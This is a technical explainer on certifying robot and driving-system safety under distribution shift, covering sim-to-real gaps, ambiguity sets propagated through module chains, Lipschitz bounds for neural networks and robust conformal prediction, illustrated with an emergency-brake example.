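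The 2026 paper's stated confidence of 95.95% concerns the average trajectory, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average runs safely down the middle. The published settings also do not reproduce the 95.95%. With a tolerance of 0.01, a variance of at most 0.007 and 1,000 samples, the paper's formula gives an error probability of 7% where the paper lists 0.28%, and the total confidence falls to about 57%. This confidence applies to one state and command at a time, but a controller needs the limit to hold at every step. A controller that moves the robot by at most 0.01 m per step also could not counteract a worst-case disturbance of 0.11 m, so a reviewer should ask which gap the controller was designed for.

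### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated results can also make an estimate from real trials more precise, without any limit on the gap. Prediction-powered inference does this by using a few pairs to correct the average of many simulated runs:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

With enough simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between paired real and simulated scores. The method therefore improves on real trials alone only if these differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires their correlation to exceed 0.5.

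*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, with scores from 0 for no grasp to 1 for success. For one control policy, the test used 60 real objects with simulated twins and 700 additional simulated objects. The correlation was 0.72, and the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. The guarantee assumes that all objects come from the same distribution, but the additional objects came from an online collection filtered for similarity to the real ones.

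The savings can be much larger when the simulator is very accurate. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real drives with simulations reconstructed from them. For one measure, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone. Badithela and colleagues warn that this kind of estimator, a control variate, does not guarantee its stated confidence in small samples. Pairs are often unavailable, but *X4Val* (2026) works without them. It reports up to 38.4% less variance in tests on driving and real robot manipulation, equivalent to about 1.6 times as many real trials.

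*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) also avoids pairing, and its intervals are valid for any number of trials. For each candidate failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets against that rate before every real trial. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The interval therefore excludes every rate against which the gambler reaches 20 coins. Simulations affect only the size of the bets, so a bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it.

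In tests that included a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, these intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. However, the "simulators" for the four-legged robot and the mobile arm were generic probability distributions, not simulations of the robots, so the results for those two show the value of good betting more than that of simulation.

None of this reduces the number of real trials needed to rule out rare failures. If no real trial fails, the best bet against a failure rate of m multiplies the gambler's coins by 1 / (1 − m) with each trial. Reaching 20 coins against m = 1% takes 299 trials, the same number as without a simulator. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit, since 300 pairs without a disagreement are still compatible with a correction of about 1%.

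*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) offers another way to reduce the need for new real trials. It tests a controller trained in simulation using real runs of an older, safe controller. For each action in an old run, the method divides the new controller's probability of choosing that action by the old controller's. The weight at each step is the product of these ratios so far. The simulator's accuracy affects how much data the test needs but not whether it is valid. The test works best for small updates. If the new controller is 5% more likely to choose each of 100 actions, the weight is already about 131, and a few such runs can dominate the result. Cutting off large weights makes the new controller look safer than it is. The three benchmarks used simulated environments in place of real ones.

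### When the gap changes with the scenario

A gap measured in one set of scenarios may not hold in another. Badithela and colleagues found this with a second control policy. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59 over four starting positions, but without the fourth position the correlation was −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The fourth position was harder both in reality and in simulation, so the simulator had probably predicted little beyond that difference. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) also reports that a walking robot's gap differs between environments.

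The size of the gap also depends on what the engineers measure. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several controllers for a mobile robot. It defines the "safety rate" as the share of tested states in which small sensor errors cannot push the controller's commands outside set safety margins. The paper's own controller and a standard one had almost the same safety rate, at 99.1% and 98.4%, but the first reached its goal in 98.3% of runs and the second in only 76.7%. Similar safety rates in simulation and reality would therefore not show that the robot reaches its goal equally often in both.

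Pooled results can hide a gap that changes with the scenario. Suppose 15 of the brake's 300 pairs were on wet roads, and that the real brake fails while its twin passes in 5% of wet approaches. The 15 wet pairs then have a 46% chance of containing no such case. If 20% of approaches in deployment are on wet roads, these failures alone occur in 1% of all approaches, ten times the brake's target. A reviewer who asks for results by condition would see that 15 pairs without a disagreement only limit the added term on wet roads to 18%.

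The reviewer can also ask the engineers to leave out one condition at a time. If the dry pairs give a margin of 0.4 m and 6 of the 15 wet pairs exceed it, the margin does not hold on wet roads. If the engineers adjusted the simulator until it matched the existing pairs, they need fresh ones, because the old pairs no longer show how well the simulator predicts new runs.

Finally, the reviewer should compare the tested car with the one on sale. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists hardware design, low-level controllers and software differences among the sources of the gap. A change to the brake firmware can therefore invalidate the measured gap even if the roads and the neural network stay the same. Distances between real and simulated camera images would not reveal that change, so the engineers would have to repeat some of the paired braking runs.

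## Carrying an ambiguity set through a chain of modules

The emergency brake in the running example is a chain of three modules. The camera-based estimator measures the distance to the car ahead, a tracker calculates the closing speed from successive distances, and a controller sets the braking based on that speed. A dirty lens changes the distribution of images, but the safety requirement concerns the braking. The engineers therefore need to know how much a given shift in the images can change the distribution of the braking.

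### How one module changes the radius

If a module computes f(x) from an input x with distribution P, the distribution of its output is the pushforward of P, written f#P. It gives an output event A the same probability that P gives to the inputs that lead to A:

(f#P)(A) = P(f⁻¹(A))

For a test set of 10,000 equally weighted frames, the pushforward is the 10,000 outputs with equal weight.

Suppose the module has Lipschitz constant L, and Q is any distribution within a W₁ distance r of P.

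1. Take the cheapest transport plan from P to Q. It moves inputs by at most r on average.
2. Apply f to both ends of every move. This gives a plan from f#P to f#Q.
3. A move of length d becomes a move of at most L · d, so the new plan moves outputs by at most L · r on average.

The cheapest plan between the two output distributions cannot cost more than this one, so

W₁(f#P, f#Q) ≤ L · r

The same argument works for W₂ and W∞. If the engineers define the radius as an average squared distance without taking the square root, the factor is L², as Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*.

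The new ball usually contains distributions that the module cannot produce. Tam and Pesenti (2025), in *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, give the example of a module that outputs sin(x), with L = 1. With a radius of 3, the new ball contains a distribution whose values all lie between 2 and 4, although a sine never exceeds 1.

### A chain of three modules

The constants multiply along a chain. Suppose the distance estimate changes by at most 1.5 m per pixel of added blur. The tracker subtracts two distances measured one second apart, and because these could be wrong in opposite directions, its constant is 2 m/s per metre. (The shift of a pair of frames counts as the larger of the two shifts.) The controller changes its braking by at most 1.2 m/s² per m/s. The three modules therefore multiply the radius by 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6.

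| Quantity | Radius |
|---|---|
| Blur in the images | 0.05 pixels |
| Estimated distance | 0.075 m |
| Closing speed | 0.15 m/s |
| Braking | 0.18 m/s² |

If the tracker instead subtracted distances measured 0.1 seconds apart, its constant would be 20, and the final radius would be 1.8 m/s².

A W∞ ball limits the shift in every braking command to 0.18 m/s², whereas a W₁ ball applies that limit only to the average shift, so up to 18% of commands could shift by 1 m/s².

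The first constant also converts a radius in pixels into the radius in metres required for the estimator's own contract. If every frame may blur by up to 0.1 pixels, the estimator's error changes by at most 0.15 m. In the earlier test with a 0.15 m buffer, the 95% upper limit on the share of frames that fail or lie in the buffer was 0.74%, so the 1% contract holds. For a W₁ ball, the same test supports the contract only for an average shift of up to 0.38 mm, which corresponds to 0.00025 pixels of blur.

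Engineers can choose where in the chain to set the radius. Boso and colleagues set it for a few parameters that describe the starting conditions of a physical model, such as the traffic along a highway. They then use the Lipschitz rule to convert it into a radius at each location. The sampling radius then depends on the number of parameters, which avoids the slow convergence in high dimensions.

Multiplying constants can greatly overstate the final radius, because one module may shrink the direction that another stretches. Suppose one module doubles its first input and divides its second by ten, and the next divides the first by ten and doubles the second. The product of their constants is 4, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.2. For linear modules, Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues avoid this overstatement by keeping the radius and redefining the distance between two outputs as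 the smallest distance between inputs that produce them. The resulting ball is exact if the module can produce every possible output.

### Feedback loops

Braking changes the distance that the camera measures next, so the chain's output affects its next input. If each step multiplies the radius by L, T steps multiply it by Lᵀ. Over 10 steps, a factor of 1.1 becomes 2.6 and a factor of 1.5 becomes 58.

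New disturbances also enter at every step. If they are independent of the state and their distribution has its own radius s, Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues show that the two radii add:

r(t + 1) = L · r(t) + s

The table starts from a radius of 1.

| Factor per step | Radius after 10 steps, s = 0 | Radius after 10 steps, s = 1 | Long-run radius, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 5 |
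| 1.0 | 1 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18.5 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 58 | 171 | no limit |

A loop whose factor L is below 1 is a contraction, so the effect of old shifts fades and the radius settles at s / (1 − L). This radius can still be large. For example, it is 100 times s when L = 0.99.

The addition rule fails if the disturbance depends on the state. Suppose each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If they are independent, their sum is zero half the time. If they are always equal, the sum is never zero, and its distribution lies at a W₁ distance of 1 from the independent case, even though the state and the disturbance each have the same distribution as before. Rain could create this dependence in a car by blurring the camera and making the road slippery at the same time.

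A stable loop can also have a one-step factor above 1. For example, if each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the one-step Lipschitz constant is about 2.12. Multiplying that constant over ten steps gives a bound of about 1,800, but the ten steps together shrink the difference between any two states to less than 4% of its original size. Bounding several steps as a single function avoids this overestimate.

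A loose constant for a single module can have a similar effect. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) propagates W₂ balls through several simulated systems. The ambiguity sets settled as expected for a contracting system, but slowly expanded for a neural-network model of a pendulum. The paper attributes this expansion to the difficulty of bounding networks tightly.

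### Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. This works because common activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), never increase the distance between two inputs.

The product is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible and that every neuron responds fully. Consider a network with two neurons that computes

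|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network that computes |x| with two ReLU neurons has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because only one of the neurons is active at a time. Each of its two layers has a constant of √2, so the product of the layer constants is 2. Ten such networks in a row still compute |x|, so the true constant is still 1, but the product is 1,024.

LipSDP, a method from 2019, also uses the fact that when a neuron's input changes by v, its output changes by between 0 and v. It combines these limits for all neurons in one optimisation problem. For the |x| network it gives the exact constant of 1, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of layers. ECLipsE splits the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so its computation grows only in proportion to depth.

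*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) also restricts the inputs to a region around a chosen point and calculates the range of values each neuron can take there. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 if it stays positive throughout the region and 0 if it stays negative. In tests on random networks and on networks trained to read handwritten digits, the bound approached the exact value as the region shrank.

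| Method | Guaranteed upper bound? | Tightness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Product over layers | Yes | Often very loose, but fast |
| Sampling, such as CLEVER | No | Often close to the true local constant, and scales well |
| LipSDP | Yes | Often tight, but expensive for deep networks |
| ECLipsE | Yes | Nearly as tight as LipSDP, with cost proportional to depth |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Yes, within the region | Close to exact for small regions, with cost proportional to depth |
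| LipMIP | Yes | Exact for ReLU networks on a bounded domain, but very expensive |

The comparison of ECLipsE with LipSDP comes from *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), and the assessments of CLEVER and LipMIP come from the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples cannot support a guarantee, because the network may be steepest between the samples.

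A local Lipschitz constant suits a W∞ ball, which keeps every input near its starting point. W₁ and W₂ balls let a few inputs move far outside the region where that constant holds, and the network may be steeper there. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a motion planner, handles this by applying the Lipschitz rule within a bounded region and separately limiting the probability of leaving it.

### Detection thresholds and mode switches

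The Lipschitz rule fails when a module's output jumps, as the pass/fail loss does at the 2 m limit. For example, an emergency brake that applies full force below a 30 m danger threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The earlier buffer argument provides a substitute here too. Suppose 1% of estimates lie within 0.5 m of the threshold, and the average shift is at most 1 cm. Then at most 1% + 0.01 / 0.5 = 3% of decisions change. The engineers can use 0.03 as the total variation radius for the next module.

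### Approximating the distribution by a few points

In a feedback loop, the pushforward soon becomes too complicated to calculate exactly. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, replace it at each step by a distribution on a limited number of points:

1. Divide the space into regions and choose a point c_k in each. Move each region's probability π_k to its point.
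2. Calculate the W₂ distance θ of this move, or an upper limit on it.
3. Apply f to the points, which gives the centre of the next ball.
4. Calculate the radius of the next ball and repeat.

The plain Lipschitz rule would give a radius of L · (r + θ). Figueiredo and colleagues instead find two numbers for each point, a slope term α_k and an offset β_k, such that for every input x

‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖² ≤ α_k · ‖x − c_k‖² + β_k

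The next radius is then

√( α_max · (r + θ)² + Σ π_k · β_k )

where α_max is the largest of the slope terms. The plain rule is the special case with α_k = L² and no offsets. The new version improves on it when the function is steep only in unlikely places. A point there can use an offset instead of a large slope term, and the offset counts only in proportion to the point's probability. Offsets can also absorb jumps of limited size.

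For example, the sigmoid function has a maximum slope of 0.25, at zero, but a straight line from its value at x = 5 to any other point on the curve has a slope of at most 0.13. The inequality still has to hold for all inputs, however far away, because the ball may contain distributions that put probability on distant inputs. Checking each region separately is enough only when the input distribution is known exactly.

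If the system contracts with a factor L below 1 and each approximation step moves the distribution by at most θ, the long-run error is at most θ · L / (1 − L). For L = 0.8, this bound is 4θ.

The table shows W₂ distances between the true distribution and the approximation after 10 steps, with 100 points per step.

| System | Monte Carlo estimate | Bound with slopes and offsets | Plain Lipschitz bound |
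|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network layer, 3 dimensions | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.345 |
| Four linked water tanks | 0.077 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley | 0.076 | 3.00 | 98.97 |

The two bounds are equal for the tanks because their equation is linear. For Mountain Car, the plain bound reaches about 10¹⁴ after 50 steps, while the better bound settles near 3.2. But the model clips the car's two state variables to a range of 1.7 each before adding noise, so the true error cannot exceed about 2.6. The better bound is informative for the first five steps, when it is at most 1.44, but by step 7 it exceeds this trivial limit.

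Figueiredo and colleagues also tested a 10-dimensional network model. Its error bound shrank towards zero as they added points when the input distribution was known. When the distribution was uncertain, the bound stopped growing once the input radius was large enough, because the network's output is bounded. But the model is a single layer in which each output depends on only one input, and nine of the ten weights are at most 0.03. These results are therefore weak evidence about deep networks, whose layers mix their inputs.

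The placement of the points matters more in higher dimensions. In a four-dimensional test with 1,000 points, optimised placement gave a bound of 0.21, compared with 0.62 for evenly spaced points.

All the figures in the table are for a starting distribution and noise that are known exactly, so they measure approximation error and not distribution shift. An engineer who expects a shift has to start from a positive radius and add the radius of the noise.

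### Sets that a module cannot stretch

A total variation radius cannot grow when the distribution passes through a fixed module. Every output event corresponds to an input event, so two distributions cannot differ more on outputs than on inputs. The same holds for every other f-divergence, because a module that gives several inputs the same output averages their probability ratios, and averaging cannot increase a convex function's mean value. These results don't require a Lipschitz constant, so they also apply to modules with thresholds or mode switches.

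Aolaritei and colleagues prove that a module with Lipschitz constant L maps a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with limits ε and ρ into one with limits L · ε and ρ. The proof applies the module to both ends of a transport plan. Moves of at most ε become moves of at most L · ε, so the share of longer moves is still at most ρ. For the estimator, let ε be 0.1 pixels of blur and ρ be 0.2% of frames. The errors then move by at most 0.15 m in all but 0.2% of frames. Adding this share to the 0.74% from the buffer test gives 0.94%, which is just within the contract.

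| Set | After one fixed module | When each step adds a new shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball | Radius multiplied by L | New radius added, if the disturbance is independent |
| Total variation ball | Radius the same or smaller | Radii add |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | Radius the same or smaller | Radii add |
| Lévy–Prokhorov ball | ε multiplied by L, ρ unchanged | Both limits add to the old ones |
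| Mean-and-covariance set | Exact formula for linear modules, no general rule for others | Means and covariances add, if the disturbance is independent |

These rules assume that the ball describes the module's whole input. The tracker uses two frames for each speed estimate, so exceptions in 0.2% of frames can corrupt up to 0.4% of its estimates. If each approach has 100 frames, the exceptions could affect up to 20% of approaches. A radius that looks harmless for single frames can therefore be far too large for a brake that is allowed to fail in only 0.1% of approaches.

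### What each module's contract must state

For the chain to hold, the contract of every module needs to specify:

- the input quantity, its unit and the distance that measures shifts in it
- the nominal input distribution, and the type and radius of the set around it
- the module's Lipschitz constant, the region where it holds, and an allowance for jumps
- the nominal output distribution, and the type and radius of the set around it
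- which inputs may depend on each other, including successive frames

The output set of each module must then lie inside the input set of the next. The two sets may have different centres, so comparing their radii is not enough. Suppose the tracker's team tested it on laser-scanner distances instead of the estimator's outputs. If the estimator's average absolute error is 0.40 m, the two centres may be up to 0.40 m apart. The tracker's input radius then has to increase from 0.075 to 0.475 m, which raises the final radius for the braking from 0.18 to 1.14 m/s².

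Retraining the estimator changes both its constant and its output distribution, so the engineers have to recheck every later module, even if those modules are unchanged. They also have to combine the contracts' confidence levels, as with the separate limits for day, night and rain.

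## Prediction sets that keep their coverage under shift

A single distance estimate, such as 30 m, gives the controller no information about how large the error might be. The estimator could instead output a range, such as 29 to 31 m. This range is a prediction set, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. The estimator's contract fixes an error limit of 2 m and restricts how often errors may exceed it. With a prediction set, the engineers fix how often the range may miss the true value, then calculate how wide it has to be.

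### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the width from data, without assuming a shape for the error distribution. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Set aside N calibration frames with known distances that played no part in training.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the network's output. For the distance estimator, this can be the absolute error in metres.
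3. Compute the score of every calibration frame and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted miss rate α, take score number k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and call it q.
5. For a new frame, include every distance whose score would be at most q. Here that is the estimate plus or minus q.

With 1,000 calibration frames and α = 5%, k is 951. If the 951st smallest score is 1.00 m, the prediction set is the estimate ± 1.00 m.

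The guarantee requires the calibration frames and the new frame to be exchangeable. By the same argument as for past shifts, all 1,001 ranks of the new score are then equally likely, so the new score is among the lowest 951 with probability 951/1,001, or just over 95%. The guarantee holds for any network, though a bad network produces wide sets.

Under shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested 95% prediction intervals on nine regression datasets by reweighting the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Coverage often fell below 95%, sometimes far below, even when the shift was small.

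### Adding a margin for a Lévy–Prokhorov ball

Suppose the engineers expect a Lévy–Prokhorov shift, in which a share ρ of the scores may change arbitrarily and the rest may move by at most ε. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the worst-case quantile is

worst-case quantile at 1 − α = (nominal quantile at 1 − α + ρ) + ε

The formula widens the set by raising the level by ρ, to make up for the scores that may become misses, and by adding ε, to cover the small movements of all the others. No smaller value works for the whole ball, because some distributions in it require values arbitrarily close to this one.

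Suppose the 95%, 97% and 98% quantiles of the estimator's error are 1.00, 1.20 and 1.35 m. For 95% coverage with ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1 m, the engineers take the 97% quantile and add 0.1 m, which gives ±1.30 m.

For 99% coverage, the same ρ would require a 101% quantile. No finite set is wide enough, because the 2% of frames that may change arbitrarily could all be misses. ρ therefore has to be smaller than the permitted miss rate. With the earlier limits for blur, ε = 0.15 m and ρ = 0.2%, 99% coverage requires the 99.2% quantile. If the margins are evenly spread, that quantile is 1.75 m. Adding ε gives a set of ± 1.90 m, just inside the contract's 2 m limit.

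These figures apply when the quantiles are known. When they are estimated from N calibration frames, a threshold equal to the kth smallest score plus ε covers a new frame with probability at least k / (N + 1) − ρ. For 95% coverage with 1,000 frames and ρ = 0.02, the engineers need the 971st smallest score. Aolaritei and colleagues use the quantile at level 1 − α + ρ + (2 + ρ − α) / N, which gives the 972nd and is slightly more cautious.

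They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet) with a coverage target of 90%. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced 1% to 5% of the correct labels with neighbouring ones. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the robust sets maintained it. The robust sets were much smaller than those from a chi-squared ball on MNIST and about the same size on ImageNet.

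However, Aolaritei and colleagues knew the size of the shift and set ρ to the share of labels they had changed. A Lipschitz constant estimated from data made ε too large to be practical, so they used a constant of 2. This worked in the tests but does not prove that the shifted data lay inside the ball. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with a real shift to new camera locations, they measured coverage for many combinations of ε and ρ. The best combinations reached 90% coverage with about 7 of 182 possible classes in each prediction set. Finding them required the correct labels from the new locations, which an engineer would not have before deployment.

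### Reweighting balls and run-time verification

For f-divergence balls, Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst-case quantile is also a nominal quantile at a raised level. The level depends only on the type of divergence, the radius and α. It comes from the earlier calculation of a perturbed risk level, with a miss in place of a failure: if that level is p, the engineers use the quantile at 1 − p. For a chi-squared radius of 0.01, 95% coverage requires the 96.8% quantile. For 99% coverage, p is 0.38%, as before, so the engineers use the 99.62% quantile. (Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of ½, which halves the radius of the same ball.)

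The estimator's 99% set is then ± 1.96 m. This ball gives a finite set, unlike the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.02, but only because it excludes kinds of input that never occur in the nominal distribution. If the radius is too small, the loss of coverage is still predictable. For example, if the actual shift is 0.04 instead of 0.01, the coverage of the 95% set could fall to 93.2%.

Cauchois and colleagues also propose two ways to estimate the radius. According to Aolaritei and colleagues, one assumes a collection of directions in which the data might shift, and the other solves an optimisation problem. Cauchois and colleagues call their approach well motivated but heuristic.

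Using a single ball for inputs and answers together can also make prediction sets larger than necessary. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) handles changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers, and obtains more efficient sets. Engineers can often estimate a change in the inputs from unlabelled data, so they need a worst-case allowance mainly for changes in the relation.

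In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use f-divergence balls to check a control system while it is running. Their method predicts the rest of a run from what has happened so far and computes the margin by which the predicted run meets its specification. They use simulated runs to measure how much such predictions overstate this margin, and the raised quantile allows for the difference between simulation and reality.

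For the emergency brake, the margin could be the smallest distance between the cars. If the monitor predicts 1.5 m and the robust 95% quantile of the overstatement is 1.2 m, the brake keeps a distance of at least 0.3 m with 95% probability. Zhao and colleagues also give a version that calibrates each part of a specification separately, so an operator can see which part is at risk. They tested the approach in a drone swarm simulator, where one drone that ignored the normal control strategy could cause the shift. The guarantee assumes a known limit on the divergence between whole runs, which they say is often not known exactly in practice.

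### Coverage for one calibration set

Like the rule for past shifts, split conformal prediction guarantees its 95% coverage only on average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, from August 2026, measures the effect in 1,000 random splits of ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images each. Prediction sets with a 90% target had an average coverage of 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90%.

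A binomial calculation like the one behind the Clopper–Pearson limit fixes this by choosing a higher score. For the estimator, the choices with 1,000 calibration frames are:

| Guarantee of 95% coverage | Score used | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, on average over calibration sets | 951st | ± 1.00 m |
| ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1 m, on average over calibration sets | 971st | ± 1.30 m |
| Same shift, for this calibration set with 95% confidence | 980th | ± 1.45 m |

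Without shift, the last kind of guarantee needs at least as many calibration frames as a failure-free test, such as 59 for 95% coverage or 299 for 99%. With a shift of ρ = 0.02, the minimum for 95% coverage rises to 99.

The comparison also includes a Wasserstein ball as a way to allow for sampling error. This method adds a fixed amount to the score instead of choosing a higher rank. To guarantee coverage, the amount must be inversely proportional to the lowest density in the range of scores. The distance estimator rarely makes large errors, so that density is close to zero and the amount would be very large. Tuning it to a smaller value loses the guarantee. The comparison therefore recommends conformal prediction for sampling error, unless there are too few calibration points for a finite set or the coverage must hold for every distribution in a ball. With either method, the engineers must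 still supply the size of the shift.

One test in the comparison used recorded traffic from nuScenes, a driving dataset. A simple model predicted each vehicle's position by holding its speed and direction constant for six seconds, and the prediction set was a circle around that position. The calibration data contained vehicles driving straight, and the test data contained turning ones. The target coverage was again 90%.

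| Method | Permitted shift | Average coverage | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Radius of circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | None | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| W∞ ball, for one calibration set | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, on average | 5 m and 5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, for one calibration set | 5 m and 5% | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

The robust methods restored coverage, but a prediction circle with a 30 m radius takes up most of a road junction. Improving the prediction model would help more than improving the quantile. In the same dataset, moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, so a large change of location can require almost no allowance for shift.

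On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a fixed allowance worked for mild corruption and failed as the corruption became more severe.

### Coverage in each condition

A prediction set can cover 95% of all frames but a much smaller share of rainy frames. Suppose the estimator's ± 1.00 m set misses the true value in 4% of day frames, 6% of night frames and 18% of rainy frames. If the test data is 80% day, 15% night and 5% rain, the overall miss rate is 5%. If the share of day frames then falls to 65% and the share of rainy frames rises to 20%, the overall miss rate rises to 7.1%.

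The engineers can calibrate each condition separately. The prediction set then widens in rain and narrows by day, and each set reaches 95% coverage. Coverage also holds for every future mix of the three conditions, without any ball, provided that the errors within each condition keep the same distribution. A separate Lévy–Prokhorov allowance for each condition can cover modest changes in that distribution. The main drawback is that each condition needs its own calibration frames.

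According to the 2026 comparison, exact coverage for each input is generally impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Calibrating separately for each condition also requires the system to know the condition when it makes the prediction. In the nuScenes test, separate calibration would give a circle of about 30 m for turning vehicles and 20 m for the others, but the system does not know in advance which vehicles will turn.

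### Methods that reduce the gap without a worst-case guarantee

Instead of preparing for the worst case, some methods use information about the actual shift to bring coverage closer to its target.

The best-known method is weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score by how many times as common its input is in deployment as in the calibration data. If rain becomes four times as common, each score from a rainy input counts four times as much. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues show in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that this keeps the coverage guarantee if only the distribution of inputs changes and the weights are known. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights, for example with the classifier method described earlier.

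Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, also allow the relation between inputs and answers to change. They start from a bound on the coverage gap, the difference between actual and target coverage:

coverage gap ≤ √(2 · L · W₁)

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the calibration and deployment scores, and L is the highest density of the calibration scores. The method splits W₁ into a part due to the change in inputs and a part due to the change in the relation between inputs and outputs. It reduces the first by weighting and the second while training the network. On six datasets, it reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

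A gap of 3.2 percentage points could mean coverage of 86.8% instead of 90%, which may be fine for a traffic forecast but not for a braking system. The bound is too loose to help. If the estimator's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, L is about 1.6 per metre, and the bound allows a gap of 8.9 percentage points for a shift of only 2.5 mm. The method also assumes that the deployment data are an unknown mixture of the training sources, so it does not cover a kind of weather missing from those sources.

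Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, need deployment data but not its labels. A classifier scores every possible class, so the correct class's score must lie between the lowest and the highest, even when the correct class is unknown. This limits the possible distributions of deployment scores. The method then weights the calibration data to minimise an upper bound on the coverage gap. A second version uses narrower limits based on the classifier's own probabilities, which usually hold but are not guaranteed to.

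The table shows coverage for a target of 90%, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. iWildCam has 182 possible classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet, mild corruption | ImageNet, severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Weights from estimated density ratios | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 48.2% (29) |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 74.7% (151) |
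| Optimal transport, narrower limits | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 84.0% (266) |
| Best possible weights | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.7% (339) |

Optimal transport recovered much of the lost coverage, but under severe corruption each prediction set still contained 339 classes, even with the best possible weights. A set that large is useful to the operator mainly as a signal to stop relying on the classifier.

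The bound limits the average gap over all coverage targets from 0 to 100%, not the gap at a single target such as 90%. A gap of 5 percentage points across the highest tenth of the targets, where safety requirements lie, is possible even with an average gap of 0.5 points. Correia and Louizos also warn that their weights can give worse coverage than no correction when there is little or no shift.

### Recalibrating during operation

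When the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, a system can keep adjusting its sets. In the method of Gibbs and Candès, the system updates its working miss rate α_t after every prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next set, and each success raises α_t by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one prediction in 20 is a miss.

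This works for any sequence of data and requires neither exchangeability nor a radius. Since α_t cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average miss rate over T predictions must lie within 0.96 / (γ · T) of the target. After 10,000 predictions, that is about one percentage point. Online recalibration therefore suits gradual or repeated changes that nobody can bound in advance, if a single miss does little harm. In trajectory prediction, the car can check each prediction a few seconds later by observing where the other vehicle went. A camera-based distance estimate cannot be checked this way unless another sensor measures the distance.

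The system cannot prevent the first misses after a sudden change, because it widens its prediction sets only after a miss. Suppose a knock to the camera makes every distance estimate wrong by several metres. Starting from α_t = 5%, the system needs six misses before α_t falls below zero and the set becomes unlimited. If the true distances arrive six seconds late and the system makes two predictions a second, it makes another 12 predictions before it can respond to the first miss. A larger γ makes the system react faster but also makes the set width fluctuate more.

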